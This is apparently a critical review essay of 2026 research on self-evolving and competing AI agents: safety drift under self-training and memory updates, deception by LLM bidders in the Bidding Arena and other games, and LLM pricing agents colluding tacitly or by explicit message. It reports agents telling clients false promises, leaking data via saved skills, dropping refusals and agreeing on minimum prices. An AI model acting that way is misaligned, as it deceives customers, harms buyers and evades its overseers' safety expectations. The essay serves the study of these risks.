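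In the investment scenario, at least, the restraint that eroded was a newly trained reluctance to join a profitable joint venture. Only that recent training supported the reluctance, whereas a great deal of earlier training supports a refusal to cheat customers. The game shows that a few rounds of results can outweigh a trained preference, but it cannot show how fast they would outweigh a prohibition on harming others.

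The last test is group bargaining, in which eight agents with opposing roles negotiate a number, such as a night-time noise limit that bar owners want higher and residents want lower. In each of six rounds, every agent proposes a value and scores the others' proposals, and the number moves by the average proposed change, weighted by those scores. A proposal counts as a violation if it doesn't move the number in the direction the agent's role favours. Violations increased over the rounds for Qwen3-4B without extra training and for GPT-4.1-mini, and the GPT models often got worse from about the third round. The DPO-trained model kept its violations low throughout, which fits poorly with Han and colleagues' general conclusion that such training offers only a limited defence.

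The reward in this test compares the actual change in the limit with the change the agent proposed, regardless of the agent's role. If the limit is 60 decibels and the group moves it to 55, a bar owner that proposed 70 receives −0.5, while one that proposed 50 would receive +0.5. The prompt tells agents that they "generally prefer" one direction but that their overall objective is to maximise reward. An agent that changes sides is putting the second instruction ahead of the first. This may also be why groups split seven to one produced the most violations, since a lone agent that sticks to its role will usually be on the losing side.

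### Drift without rivals

Shao and colleagues ran four tests, each on a different part of an agent. In one, a coding agent's refusals fell by almost half, though it faced no opponent.

| Part that changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses to harmful requests | above 62% | 59.5% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Tools | Cases with unsafe reuse of self-made tools | no comparison | 65.5% |
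| Workflow | Harmful coding requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The weights changed through self-training, in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Every self-trained model became less safe, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful. In a run of 200 training steps, the decline was gradual. When an agent's memory changed instead, its safety could fail suddenly. In a simulation of the refund problem described earlier, the service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, but its safety had collapsed by round 60, after one unreasonable refund earned it a high rating.

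The workflow result arose because automatic optimisation had produced a process that makes three attempts at a task and selects among them, which is a sensible way to write better code. When the request was for malicious code, the selection step tended to pick more detailed attempts, which were also more harmful.

The 65.5% figure for tools is an average over eight models and 25 cases in which an agent built a tool for a harmless job and later reused it where security mattered. That rate is bad, but it isn't evidence of drift, because Shao and colleagues didn't have any agent write the same tool from scratch for the second job. Their test with 371 samples of outside code containing hidden malicious content isn't evidence of drift either. Even the most careful model refused only 7.28% of the samples, which shows poor vigilance, but the agents may have had that problem from the start.

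*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each updating agent with a twin that never updates. The updating agent, a personal assistant, did ordinary jobs under pressure to be quick and thorough, and revised its instructions, memory or tools along the way. One agent, for example, built a tool in which removing private details was an option instead of the default. After the updates were frozen, both agents took the same 720 safety tests. An automated search had picked these tests by looking for cases in which the updated agent failed and its twin did not, so the result, 316 failures for the updated agents and none for the twins, is largely built in. Across all 3,435 candidate tests that the search generated, the updated agents failed 1,105 (32%) and the twins 833 (24%). This difference of eight percentage points is a more believable estimate of the effect, though still a generous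 one, because the search was steering the candidates towards failure. The updated agents were also more useful, completing 47.2% of the 720 tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins.

Saved procedures preserve a violation better than the notes in Vaid's experiment did. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) alternated harmful tasks with related harmless ones and let agents store what they had learned as reusable skills. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and wants it saved as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the leaking script again. All 21 combinations of agent and updating method stored unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in a new session containing only harmless requests. The experimenters planted the original violations, so the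 study shows that violations can persist but not how they arise.

These agents had no competitors, and the main thing they lost was caution. Competition could add a steady reward for particular violations, such as a false promise that wins a contract, and agents would then drift toward those violations. None of these experiments directly compares agents with and without competitors.

### Whether safety must vanish

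Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents cannot keep evolving, remain isolated from outside correction and stay safe all at once. Their examples come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Their argument starts from an ideal distribution π* over everything the agents might write, concentrated on safe outputs. P_t is the distribution of what the agents actually write in round t, and the distance between the two measures the loss of safety:

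D(π* ‖ P_t) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / P_t(z)], summed over all outputs z.

In an isolated society, the state of the agents in the next round, Θ_(t+1), depends only on their present state Θ_t and on chance. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then implies that the agents' information about the ideal cannot increase:

I(π*; Θ_(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

To explain why safety should decline, Wang and colleagues suppose that the agents train on N samples of their own output each round. A kind of safe behaviour with probability p is missing from all N samples with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about 37% when p = 1/N. Missing behaviour gets no reinforcement and becomes rarer, so it is even more likely to be missing from the next round. This is quite a plausible account of how agents might lose a rarely needed refusal.

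The argument is not an impossibility proof. The inequality allows the information to stay constant, as it would if the agents reread an unchanging rulebook every round. If π* is one fixed distribution rather than an unknown quantity, the mutual information is zero from the start and the inequality is uninformative. The step from "missing" to "fading" is an added assumption about how training works, and the theorem applies only once some safe behaviour has already become rare. The corollary states that isolated evolution "typically" degrades safety, although the paper's title uses "always".

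The measure of safety is also a problem because it treats lost variety as lost safety. Suppose the ideal is an even split between two harmless answers, and the agents come to give one of them 99% of the time. Their distance from the ideal rises from 0 to about 1.6, although every answer is still harmless. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this case and count it as degradation, so a society that has only become repetitive can get the same score as a dangerous one.

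Moltbook is a poor test of the theory because it is not isolated. AI Safety Newsletter's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* notes that it isn't always clear whether a post came from an agent, a prankster or someone prompting an agent to be disruptive. The examples are also open to other readings. Wang and colleagues label one exchange a collusion attack, but in it an agent posts a secret access key and others, amid some joking, correctly advise replacing it immediately. *Agents in the Wild*, a study of 27,269 Moltbook agents over nine days, found 21 pro-human expressions for every anti-human one. It also found that adversarial posts attracted six times as much engagement as normal ones, which would be worrying if agents learned to write whatever attracts attention.

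The controlled experiment in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* is more informative. Two systems built on the small model Qwen3-8B evolved for 20 rounds, one through reinforcement learning and the other through memory. Under attacks designed to break the model's refusals, the harmfulness of the reinforcement-learning system's responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The memory system became vulnerable more slowly but lost truthfulness faster. Both results agree with those of Shao and colleagues. But the experiment had no comparison group that received outside correction, so it cannot show that isolation was the cause.

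The definition of isolation may be the most useful part of the theory for agents that compete. A society counts as isolated if its updates bring in no new information about the safety standard, however much other information they bring in. A bidding agent that deals with customers all day can still meet that condition if it learns from them only whether it won.

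## Deception in bidding and auctions

In Ying and colleagues' Bidding Arena experiment, agents learn whether they won and see the client's comments. Both reflect what the bidders claimed, regardless of whether it was true, so an agent that revises its strategy using this feedback has little reason to become more honest. A researcher who wants to find out whether it becomes less honest first has to decide what to count.

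### What counts as deception

*Lying and Deception* discusses the standard philosophical definition, under which you lie if you say something you believe is false, intending to deceive. Some philosophers think the intent is unnecessary, but a lie differs from a mistake because the speaker believes the statement is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, you can't lie by omission, because a lie requires a statement. Deception is broader than lying, and in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* it also includes true but misleading statements, actions that give a false impression, and deliberate silence that leads someone to a false conclusion.

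Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions, so a workable substitute is to say that an agent deceives when it has the true information and still gives someone a false belief that serves its own goal. Suppose the sales agent has records showing that installation takes six weeks for firms like this customer's. It deceives the customer if it reads the records correctly and still promises four weeks, but if it promises four because it misread them, it has made an error. It also deceives if it says, truthfully, that most firms are running within a month when its records show that this customer won't be. Calling the software "a joy to use" is only puffery, praise too vague for anyone to check or rely on.

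Bluffing is harder to classify. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand misleads opponents, but the bluff is acceptable because they accepted that risk when they sat down. In the Bidding Arena's "deception allowed" condition, only the bidder is told that deception is permitted. The client doesn't know and so hasn't consented, which means the bidder's lie isn't a bluff, though the permission still matters for deciding whether anyone specified the lie.

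Ying and colleagues define deception as behaviour that deliberately misleads others to improve the chance of winning. Their auditor, however, only counts discrepancies between a bidder's statements and its private profile, so it would count honest mistakes and could miss true statements meant to mislead. A price can also depart from the profile without being a lie. If a developer whose minimum is $6,500 offers to do the job for $5,000 and would honour that price, it has made a bad deal but has not lied.

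*When Agents Lie* records each agent's private plan before its public announcement and final action, which gives better evidence of intent. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements were already in the private plan. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses a finer scale for bargaining agents, with 0 for outright lies, 1 for misleading but technically true statements, 2 for withholding information without lying, 3 for being open while still pursuing one's own interest, and 4 for candour that hurts the agent's own interest. Five models haggling over groceries averaged between 0.96 and 1.81. They rarely told outright lies, so a count of false statements would have missed much of what they did.

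### The Bidding Arena

The Bidding Arena has 50 scenarios, ranging from technology consulting to retail. Six models played the bidders. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering (GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Grok-4), and three were not (Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp). GPT-4o played both the client, who reads only the bids, and the auditor, who reads each statement alongside the bidder's private profile.

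In the single-turn format, each bidder submits one proposal without seeing its rival's. In the debate format, the bidders take turns and can challenge each other's claims. In the updating format, only Bidder A revises its strategy, and it does so once.

Ying and colleagues report the share of contracts won and three measures of deception. The deception rate is the share of sessions that contain at least one falsehood. For the other two, let N be the number of sessions, T the number of turns in each, and k_ij the number of false claims in turn j of session i. Intensity is the average number of false claims per session, and density is the share of turns that contain any:

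DI = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j k_ij

DD = (number of turns with k_ij > 0) / (N × T)

Without permission to lie, the results before and after the update were as follows.

| Model | Contracts won | Deception rate | Intensity | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 | 0.44 → 0.56 |
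| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 | 0.36 → 0.48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 | 0.54 → 0.70 |

The pattern was similar with permission. Qwen's wins rose from 12% to 56%, the highest figure after any update in this comparison, and GPT-5's density rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Qwen's intensity fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82, although the accompanying text describes it as rising.

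The deception rate rose by two to four sessions out of 50 for each model. Because it rose in all six, the increase is harder to dismiss than it would be in any one model. Intensity rose by about a tenth across the six. Density rose by much more, and Ying and colleagues emphasise this measure most when they argue that GPT-5 learned to ignore implicit ethical norms.

The density figures don't fit their own definition. The "before" results come from the single-turn format, in which each bidder speaks once, so a session contains a falsehood exactly when its one turn does. Density and deception rate should therefore be equal, but for GPT-5 they are 0.64 and 94%. The figures after the update raise a similar problem. The published procedure gives five turns to the session on which an agent reflects. If the later sessions also had five turns, GPT-5 with permission told falsehoods in 86% of turns,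 or 4.3 per session, which requires an average of at least 4.3 false claims per session. The reported intensity is 3.84. Counting a repeated lie only once would reconcile the two figures, but the formula doesn't do that.

There is also little sign that the agents that lied more won more. DeepSeek had the largest rise in density and the smallest gain in contracts, while GPT-5 had the largest gain in contracts and a middling rise in density. Six models are too few to establish a relationship, but these results don't support the idea that extra lying produced the extra wins.

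### The opponent and the low starting win rates

These bidders started with win rates of 2% to 10%, whereas two equally matched bidders competing for one contract should each win about half the time. The appendix lists results for Bidder B under the same model names, which suggests that each model bid against a copy of itself in the single-turn format. Bidder B did no better, and together the two bidders won at most 16% of the contracts.

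Yet the client's printed instructions require it to name Bidder A or Bidder B, so the missing contracts should have gone to someone. In the debate format, the two seats' shares do add up to 100% in every pairing. Ying and colleagues suggest that the agents initially lost because of their limited capabilities. That would make sense if the client could reject both bidders, since neither profile meets the requirements. But the client can't see the profiles, and the bidders were already misstating them in nearly every session. The client may have followed a rule that the printed prompt leaves out, or the win rate may measure something other than what the formula describes.

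Ying and colleagues don't name the model that played Bidder B in the updating runs or say whether the rival stayed the same before and after the update, which makes GPT-5's rise from 6% to 48% hard to interpret. If the client could reject both bidders, the updated agent may have become far better at closing a sale. If the client had to choose one, 48% is about what an agent would get against a copy of itself without learning anything. Running the original and revised agents against the same rival, in the same format, would show whether the update improved the agent.

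Seating is a problem in the debate results too. Bidder B won five of the seven pairings, with or without permission to lie, and Ying and colleagues don't report swapping the seats. They conclude that reasoning models put effort into elaborate lies without winning more, because these models won only 12% to 20% of debates against one another. But those figures count only wins from the first seat. When GPT-5 won 18% of its debates against Gemini, Gemini, also a reasoning model, won the other 82%. The debates do show that agents made false claims even when an opponent was free to challenge them. Without permission to lie, Bidder A still told at least one falsehood in 80% to 92% of sessions.

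GPT-4o's double role as client and auditor is less of a problem than it might seem, because its judgments were close to those of two human experts who reviewed 50 sessions. The experts agreed with its choice of winner 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 for whether a turn was deceptive. The correlation for the number of false claims was 0.89. But the experts chose winners by the client's criteria, which include whether a bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, so their agreement on winners shows only that GPT-4o applied those criteria sensibly. Real buyers might ask for references or write a penalty for late delivery into the contract, which might change how the same bids fare.

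### Honesty-guided and deception-guided reflection

Ying and colleagues compared reflection goals in 10 scenarios with three models (Gemini, Kimi and Qwen), running everything three times. The honesty-guided prompt tells the agent to win by being the best option and not to lie, because being caught would ruin its reputation. In the arena, however, nobody exposes a liar to the client and no reputation carries over to the next contract, so the agent never experiences the consequence the prompt warns about.

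Honesty-guided agents still often won. Honesty-guided Gemini won every contract, while its density fell to about 0.40, compared with 0.82 after neutral reflection. Deception-guided Kimi won 90% of contracts with a density of 0.70. These results don't suggest that guidance towards honesty makes an agent lose contracts.

It is less clear that the guidance made the agents honest. With it, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after neutral reflection and 5.5 for Kimi when the prompt encouraged it to deceive. Ying and colleagues interpret the high figures as the extra rhetorical effort that honest bidding requires, but their formula counts false claims. Taken literally, the figures mean that the agents told more lies but in fewer turns. The auditor may instead have counted something else, such as discrepancies in longer, more detailed bids. Either way,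 the experiment doesn't show how a bidder that told no lies would have fared.

The comparison of how well strategies transfer has similar limits. Each agent applied the strategy it had developed in one scenario to nine new ones. Agents that had not updated won 11% to 22% of the new contracts. The deception-guided versions of Gemini and Qwen won all of them, while the honesty-guided version of Qwen won 67%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is a general skill and that honest strategies often fail outside their original setting.

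These percentages correspond to one, two, nine and six contracts out of nine. Qwen's two versions therefore differ by three contracts, and if three losses fell at random among 18 contests, all three would fall to the same version about one time in five. Repeating the runs would make each result more stable but would not add new scenarios. The honesty-guided agent still wins three times as often as the best unrevised one, so its performance has not collapsed. In all the scenarios, the client rewards promises that the bidder can't keep, so a habit of promising whatever the client asks for would probably transfer from one to another.

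### The agents' accounts of their own lies

Ying and colleagues also examined what the agents wrote while reflecting. After neutral reflection, Gemini chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. Deception-guided Kimi worked on strengthening existing lies in 90% of turns. Under honesty guidance, Qwen decided to stop deceiving in 90% of turns, but Kimi did so in only 60% and chose deception in 30%.

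They then had the agents judge whether their own statements were deceptive and compared the answers with the auditor's. After neutral or honesty-guided reflection, the agents recognised every deception the auditor had found. After deception-guided reflection, Gemini recognised only 67% and Qwen 70%. No agent labelled an honest statement as deceptive.

The perfect scores are the best evidence in the experiment that most of the lies were not errors. An agent that can identify a false claim as soon as someone asks probably had the right information when it made the claim. The scores don't show that the agents planned every lie, since they judged their statements afterwards. They also had permission to lie in this part of the experiment, which may have made lies easier to admit.

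Ying and colleagues describe the drop after deception-guided reflection as self-deception. A simpler explanation is that the prompt had just told these agents that deceptive tactics were authorised, so they classified some of their lies as legitimate moves. The researchers didn't ask the agents afterwards for their real delivery times, which could have distinguished the two explanations. An agent that believed its own lie would repeat the false date, while one that had merely relabelled the lie would give the true date.

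The agents' excuses fit the simpler explanation. Gemini called a false budget a necessary move, Qwen pointed to its instructions to win, and Kimi described its misleading statements as ordinary bluffing. Qwen had a point, given the permission, but Kimi's defence would hold only if the other side had agreed to rules that allowed bluffing. Oddly, Gemini's example has a buyer hiding its budget from a seller, although the agents in the worked example of the arena are rival sellers.

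### Whether deception is stable

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) repeats the strongest claim about the Bidding Arena, citing the arena as evidence that deception "emerges and stabilizes" under competitive pressure. A single revision can't show this, and Ying and colleagues report no test of whether a few honest bidders would die out among deceptive ones. The result of such a test is hard to guess because the honesty-guided agents had high win rates.

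Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, point out that agents in the Bidding Arena revise themselves individually, without selection across a population. Their own experiment uses selection. Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds, and altered copies of the more profitable agents replace those that go bankrupt. The agents never learn the payment rule or their results, so they can't strategise. One market charged agents for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote but did not penalise wrong answers. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10% as agents with shorter, usually worse answers survived.

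In the experiment's control group, where agents were removed and replaced at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting a prompt can change behaviour even without selection. In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy reached 94%, but about half of that gain might have happened anyway.

The Bidding Arena has no equivalent control. Ying and colleagues could have asked some agents to rewrite their strategies without telling them whether they had won. A model asked to improve a sales pitch may make bolder claims whether or not it won the last contest. If so, the rewriting would explain the extra lies better than the pressure to win.

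### Deception without updating

Models that never revise themselves also deceive without being told to. *Four Bridges* (2026) lists recent reports of this from matrix games, long simulations and a hidden-role game. In art auctions, *Do Language Models Deceive?* found deception in 44% of competitive interactions. The models classified their own tactics, which included pretending not to be interested, and their private reasoning differed from what they showed in public. Pretending not to be interested is close to a bluff that other bidders expect at an auction. The finding isn't evidence that experience made the models more deceptive.

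*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the same percentage from a very different setting. Twenty agents running gpt-5-mini manage industry and armies while drawing on a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. Each agent can announce whom it will attack on the next turn. The share of announcements that didn't match what the agent then did was 44% without permission to lie and 65% with it. The researchers never updated the prompts during or between simulations, which they list as a limitation, so the game doesn't show self-evolution either.

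The two studies' matching 44% figures are a coincidence, since one study relies on models' descriptions of their own tactics and the other compares announcements with actions. The second method can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan. If an agent sincerely announced an attack, then called it off because its target had grown stronger, Bhandary and colleagues would count that as a bluff.

When agents were allowed to lie, the share of announcements in which they named one target and attacked another doubled from 17% to 34%, but the share in which they promised peace and then attacked stayed between about 0.4% and 2%. Remembering which neighbours had kept their word barely changed the overall rate of false announcements but made these betrayals even rarer. Every agent was allowed to lie, so the game is closer to poker than to a bid for a client's money. False announcements did not clearly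 harm the group as a whole. When agents had no memory of one another's honesty, allowing lies raised the share that survived from 26% to 40%.

Rivalry may not be the main cause of such behaviour. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation with no mention of deception or strategy in the prompts. Agents with aligned goals deceived one another in 28.65% of messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals. The competing agents sent fewer messages and hoarded resources. Much of their planning involved staying silent, which a count of deceptive messages misses, so the comparison probably understates how uncooperative they were. As resources ran down, fabrication rose two- to sevenfold between early and late rounds in all of these groups. An observer who watched only the competing agents might have blamed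 competition for the increase.

Two other simulations suggest that the pressure to deceive can come from many sources. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers in an online market that relied on reputation deceived customers at similar rates whether they faced higher platform fees, a price war or a debt crisis. *LH-DECEPTION* had an agent do a series of tasks while a supervisor evaluated its progress, with no rival bidders. Across 11 models, deception increased with the pressure of events and eroded the supervisor's trust. A client who hires the same firm repeatedly might also lose trust in it, but the client in the Bidding Arena never sees the finished work.

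### What updating added

Agents in the Bidding Arena already lied a lot before updating, and updating increased the lying slightly. There was room for a larger increase, because Kimi made far more false claims per session when the prompt encouraged deception than any model did after neutral reflection.

The share of contracts won rose much more. Even if all of that gain is real, the agents probably learned mainly how to present the promises they were already making. This could still harm clients, because a false promise does more damage when it wins the contract. But it is a different process from honest agents discovering that lying helps them win, and the Bidding Arena had no honest agents to start with. A better test of that process would start with agents that rarely lie and use scenarios in which a truthful bidder can meet the client's requirements.

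The bargaining experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, though they changed a model's weights instead of its instructions. Before training, a seller running Claude Sonnet 4.6 misled the buyer but got only 29% of the available gain, while the buyer got 70%, even though only the seller knew both sides' limits. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on its profits against a fixed opponent and tested it on the same scenarios before and after. On a scale from 0 to 4, training lowered the buyer's honesty by 0.35 points and the seller's by up to 0.72. In both cases the trained side also got better prices. One trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer could afford, so the typical buyer would have done better to refuse the deal.

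## Collusion among agents that set prices

Sellers collude when they coordinate to charge more than they would if they competed. Collusion is explicit if they communicate an agreement, and tacit if each keeps its price high only because it expects the others to do the same. Customers pay the same either way, but the difference matters to courts, because collusion is generally illegal only if there is an agreement, and to anyone monitoring the sellers, because tacit collusion leaves no messages to find.

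### When undercutting pays

Suppose two firms sell an identical product that costs them 10 per unit. In each round, 100 buyers each buy one unit from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices match. If both firms charge 15, each sells 50 units and makes a profit of 250. If one firm cuts its price to 14.99, it sells all 100 units and makes a profit of 499. But if its rival then drops its price to 10 for good, neither firm can make a profit in later rounds.

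As before, δ (the discount factor) is the weight a firm gives to each round's profit relative to the round before. Treating 499 as 500, the firm should keep its price at 15 if

250/(1 − δ) ≥ 500, which gives δ ≥ 1/2.

With n firms, each colluder earns 500/n, while an undercutter still earns nearly 500:

(500/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 500, which gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three firms therefore need a δ of at least 2/3, and eight firms need at least 7/8. In the threshold game of Han and colleagues, whether collusion spread or died out also depended on how many agents it required.

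Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general condition for two sellers. If D is the profit from undercutting, C the profit from colluding and N the profit from competing, then δ must be at least (D − C)/(D − N). They also let sellers miss a price cut. If a rival notices one with probability ρ, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

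In the example, the required δ rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if the rival notices only half of all price cuts, and to 5/6 if it notices only a fifth.

Forward-looking sellers could sustain a high price under these conditions, but a high price doesn't prove that the sellers are looking ahead. They might never have tried a lower one. Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that economists still dispute whether some apparent collusion between algorithms results from too little exploration.

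### Pricing algorithms before language models

The experiment behind most of this research is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020). Their sellers used Q-learning, an older method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry Q(s, p) estimates the long-run profit from charging price p after the sellers charged the pair of prices s in the previous round. After earning a profit π and arriving at a new pair of prices s′, the program adjusts the entry:

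Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here α sets the speed of learning, and the maximum is taken over the prices p′ available next. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that two such programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level. Although nobody had programmed them to punish price cuts, they also learned to answer a cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds.

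Few firms could train a program this way. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the procedure, they counted training as complete only once the preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. Competitors can also exploit such programs easily. Still, Lee cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). Margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

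### Language models in the same market

Fish and colleagues put language models into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Two firms each have a unit cost of 1. Their products differ a little, so a small price cut attracts some but not all of the rival's customers. The competitive (Nash) price is 1.47, and the price that maximises the firms' combined profit is 1.92.

Each of two competing firms had a GPT-4 agent that set its price for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. These notes make the agents self-evolving in a modest sense, since their memory changes with their results while their instructions and weights stay fixed. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how demand worked or that their competitor was a computer.

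Both versions of the instructions told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first, P1, added that it should not undermine profitability. The second, P2, encouraged risky experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs with each version, prices settled above the competitive level. They averaged 1.69 under P2 and were considerably higher under P1, in some runs higher than a monopolist would charge.

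The latest version of the study includes a February 2026 rerun of P1 with a much stronger model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the firms captured about 43% of the possible gain from collusion. Prices also stayed high under random changes in demand and with products of different quality. When a P1 agent faced a P2 agent, both still priced above the competitive level, but the P2 agent charged less and earned more.

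Not every model does this. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. P1 again produced higher prices than P2, and 76% of P1 runs ended above the competitive price. Under P2, however, the average price was below the competitive price, and only 29% of runs ended above it.

The agents' written plans may explain the high prices. Of the 239 sentences in those plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. An agent's plans therefore influence its prices, though these changes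 are small next to a monopoly markup of 0.92.

The agents punished price cuts only mildly. Under P1, when one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other then cut its own by about 1 cent on average, and this response faded. Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single period. With the demand in this experiment, that firm gains about 2.8 in profit and afterwards loses only about 1 from a response of that size. At face value, the punishment was too weak to make undercutting unprofitable. The agents may have kept prices high because they expected a price war that their rival would not have started.

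Fish and colleagues let the agents write notes in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show how much updating the notes contributed. It does show that collusive pricing can arise without an optimiser, and that a prompt's wording can have effects its writer might not predict. In a further test, they told P2 agents to prefer profit sooner over profit later, which should have made undercutting more attractive. The average price barely changed, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

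### Rewriting the sellers' instructions

Tian, who works at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, tested what happens when the instructions themselves evolve. In this market, product j's appeal to customers is v_j = a_j − p_j/α_j, where a_j is its quality, p_j its price and α_j, as before, a factor for price sensitivity. This factor changes gradually, so a price that worked earlier may stop working. The share of customers who buy product j is

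z_j = exp(v_j/(1 − σ)) / [D_g^σ × Σ_h D_h^(1 − σ)],

where D_g is the sum of exp(v_k/(1 − σ)) over all products k in the same group as j. Buying nothing is a group of its own, and σ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, governs substitution between products in the same group. At σ = 0 the formula reduces to the demand in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

Both sellers start with a fixed description of the job and an empty space for extra advice. In each round, they play 30 periods in each of four markets, which produces eight records, one per seller per market. A language model, the optimiser, reads the records one at a time and revises the advice after each. Both sellers then use the revised advice. Three rounds involve 24 revisions. The optimiser may write only general advice, without specific prices. This rule is meant to keep the advice from becoming a secret channel between the sellers.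 Tian used GPT-5.2.

The sellers already priced above the competitive level before any optimisation. After three rounds, their prices were steadier and their profits more even, and each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under monopoly (p = 0.0303 for the third round against the start). Their total profit did not change significantly, but individual profits can move closer to the monopoly level without changing the total. For example, if each seller's monopoly profit is 18, profits of 20 and 12 differ from it by 2 and 6, while profits of 16 and 16 differ from it by 2 each, and both pairs total 32.

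The optimisation therefore seems to have made existing collusion better coordinated, but there is no clear evidence that it made collusion more profitable. Even the improvement in coordination is uncertain, because if Tian compared each of the three rounds with the start, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.09.

Tian then tried the final advice in four new markets with different demand. The sellers again held steady prices above the competitive level, which suggests that the advice wasn't tailored to the original four. But the new markets resembled the old ones, and the sellers had colluded before receiving any advice, which weakens the evidence that the advice transfers.

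The advice looks harmless. The first round was for sellers to consider their price relative to the competitor's, and to back off when a small change caused a sudden drop in sales. The second was to "ratchet" upward when competitors' prices drift up, keeping a steady gap instead of returning to an old favourite price. If both sellers follow this rule, even an accidental increase by one can lead to lasting increases by both. The third was to avoid matching the competitor exactly, stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results, and usually stay somewhat below the market leader.

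Tian interprets these rules as tacit coordination. That is plausible for the second round's advice, but the last rule is ambiguous because two sellers can't each be cheaper than the other. That rule would push prices down unless one seller accepted the role of leader. A person checking the advice for collusion would find no mention of an agreement and no obvious line to delete.

One optimiser wrote the instructions for both sellers, so the result may not hold for two firms that each optimise their own. Those firms might well end up in a price war. The shared design would be realistic if competing firms bought the same ready-made pricing assistant, a possibility Fish and colleagues also raise. Giving each seller its own optimiser would show how much of the coordination depends on sharing one.

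Developers may also retrain the pricing model on the results of its own recommendations. *Collusive Pricing Under LLM* (Cao and Hu, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that retraining less often, on larger batches, makes collusion more likely to persist once the market has started towards it, because large batches smooth out the chance events that might have restored competition.

### Agents that can talk

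Agents that can send messages don't have to infer each other's intentions from prices. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and an instruction to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all had the same costs and that a price war would only destroy their margins. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

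Even without communicating directly, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers. Anthropic also describes this as collusion, but matching alone doesn't establish it. Sellers of identical goods would also match if competition had driven their prices down to cost, and Anthropic doesn't report the price at which the agents matched. The agreed minimum prices are much clearer evidence of collusion.

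*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on an online forum, describes similar behaviour in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds through sealed bids, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices. The agents had to maximise their cumulative profit. They could send private messages, but their instructions didn't suggest any use for the messages and explicitly allowed them to stay silent.

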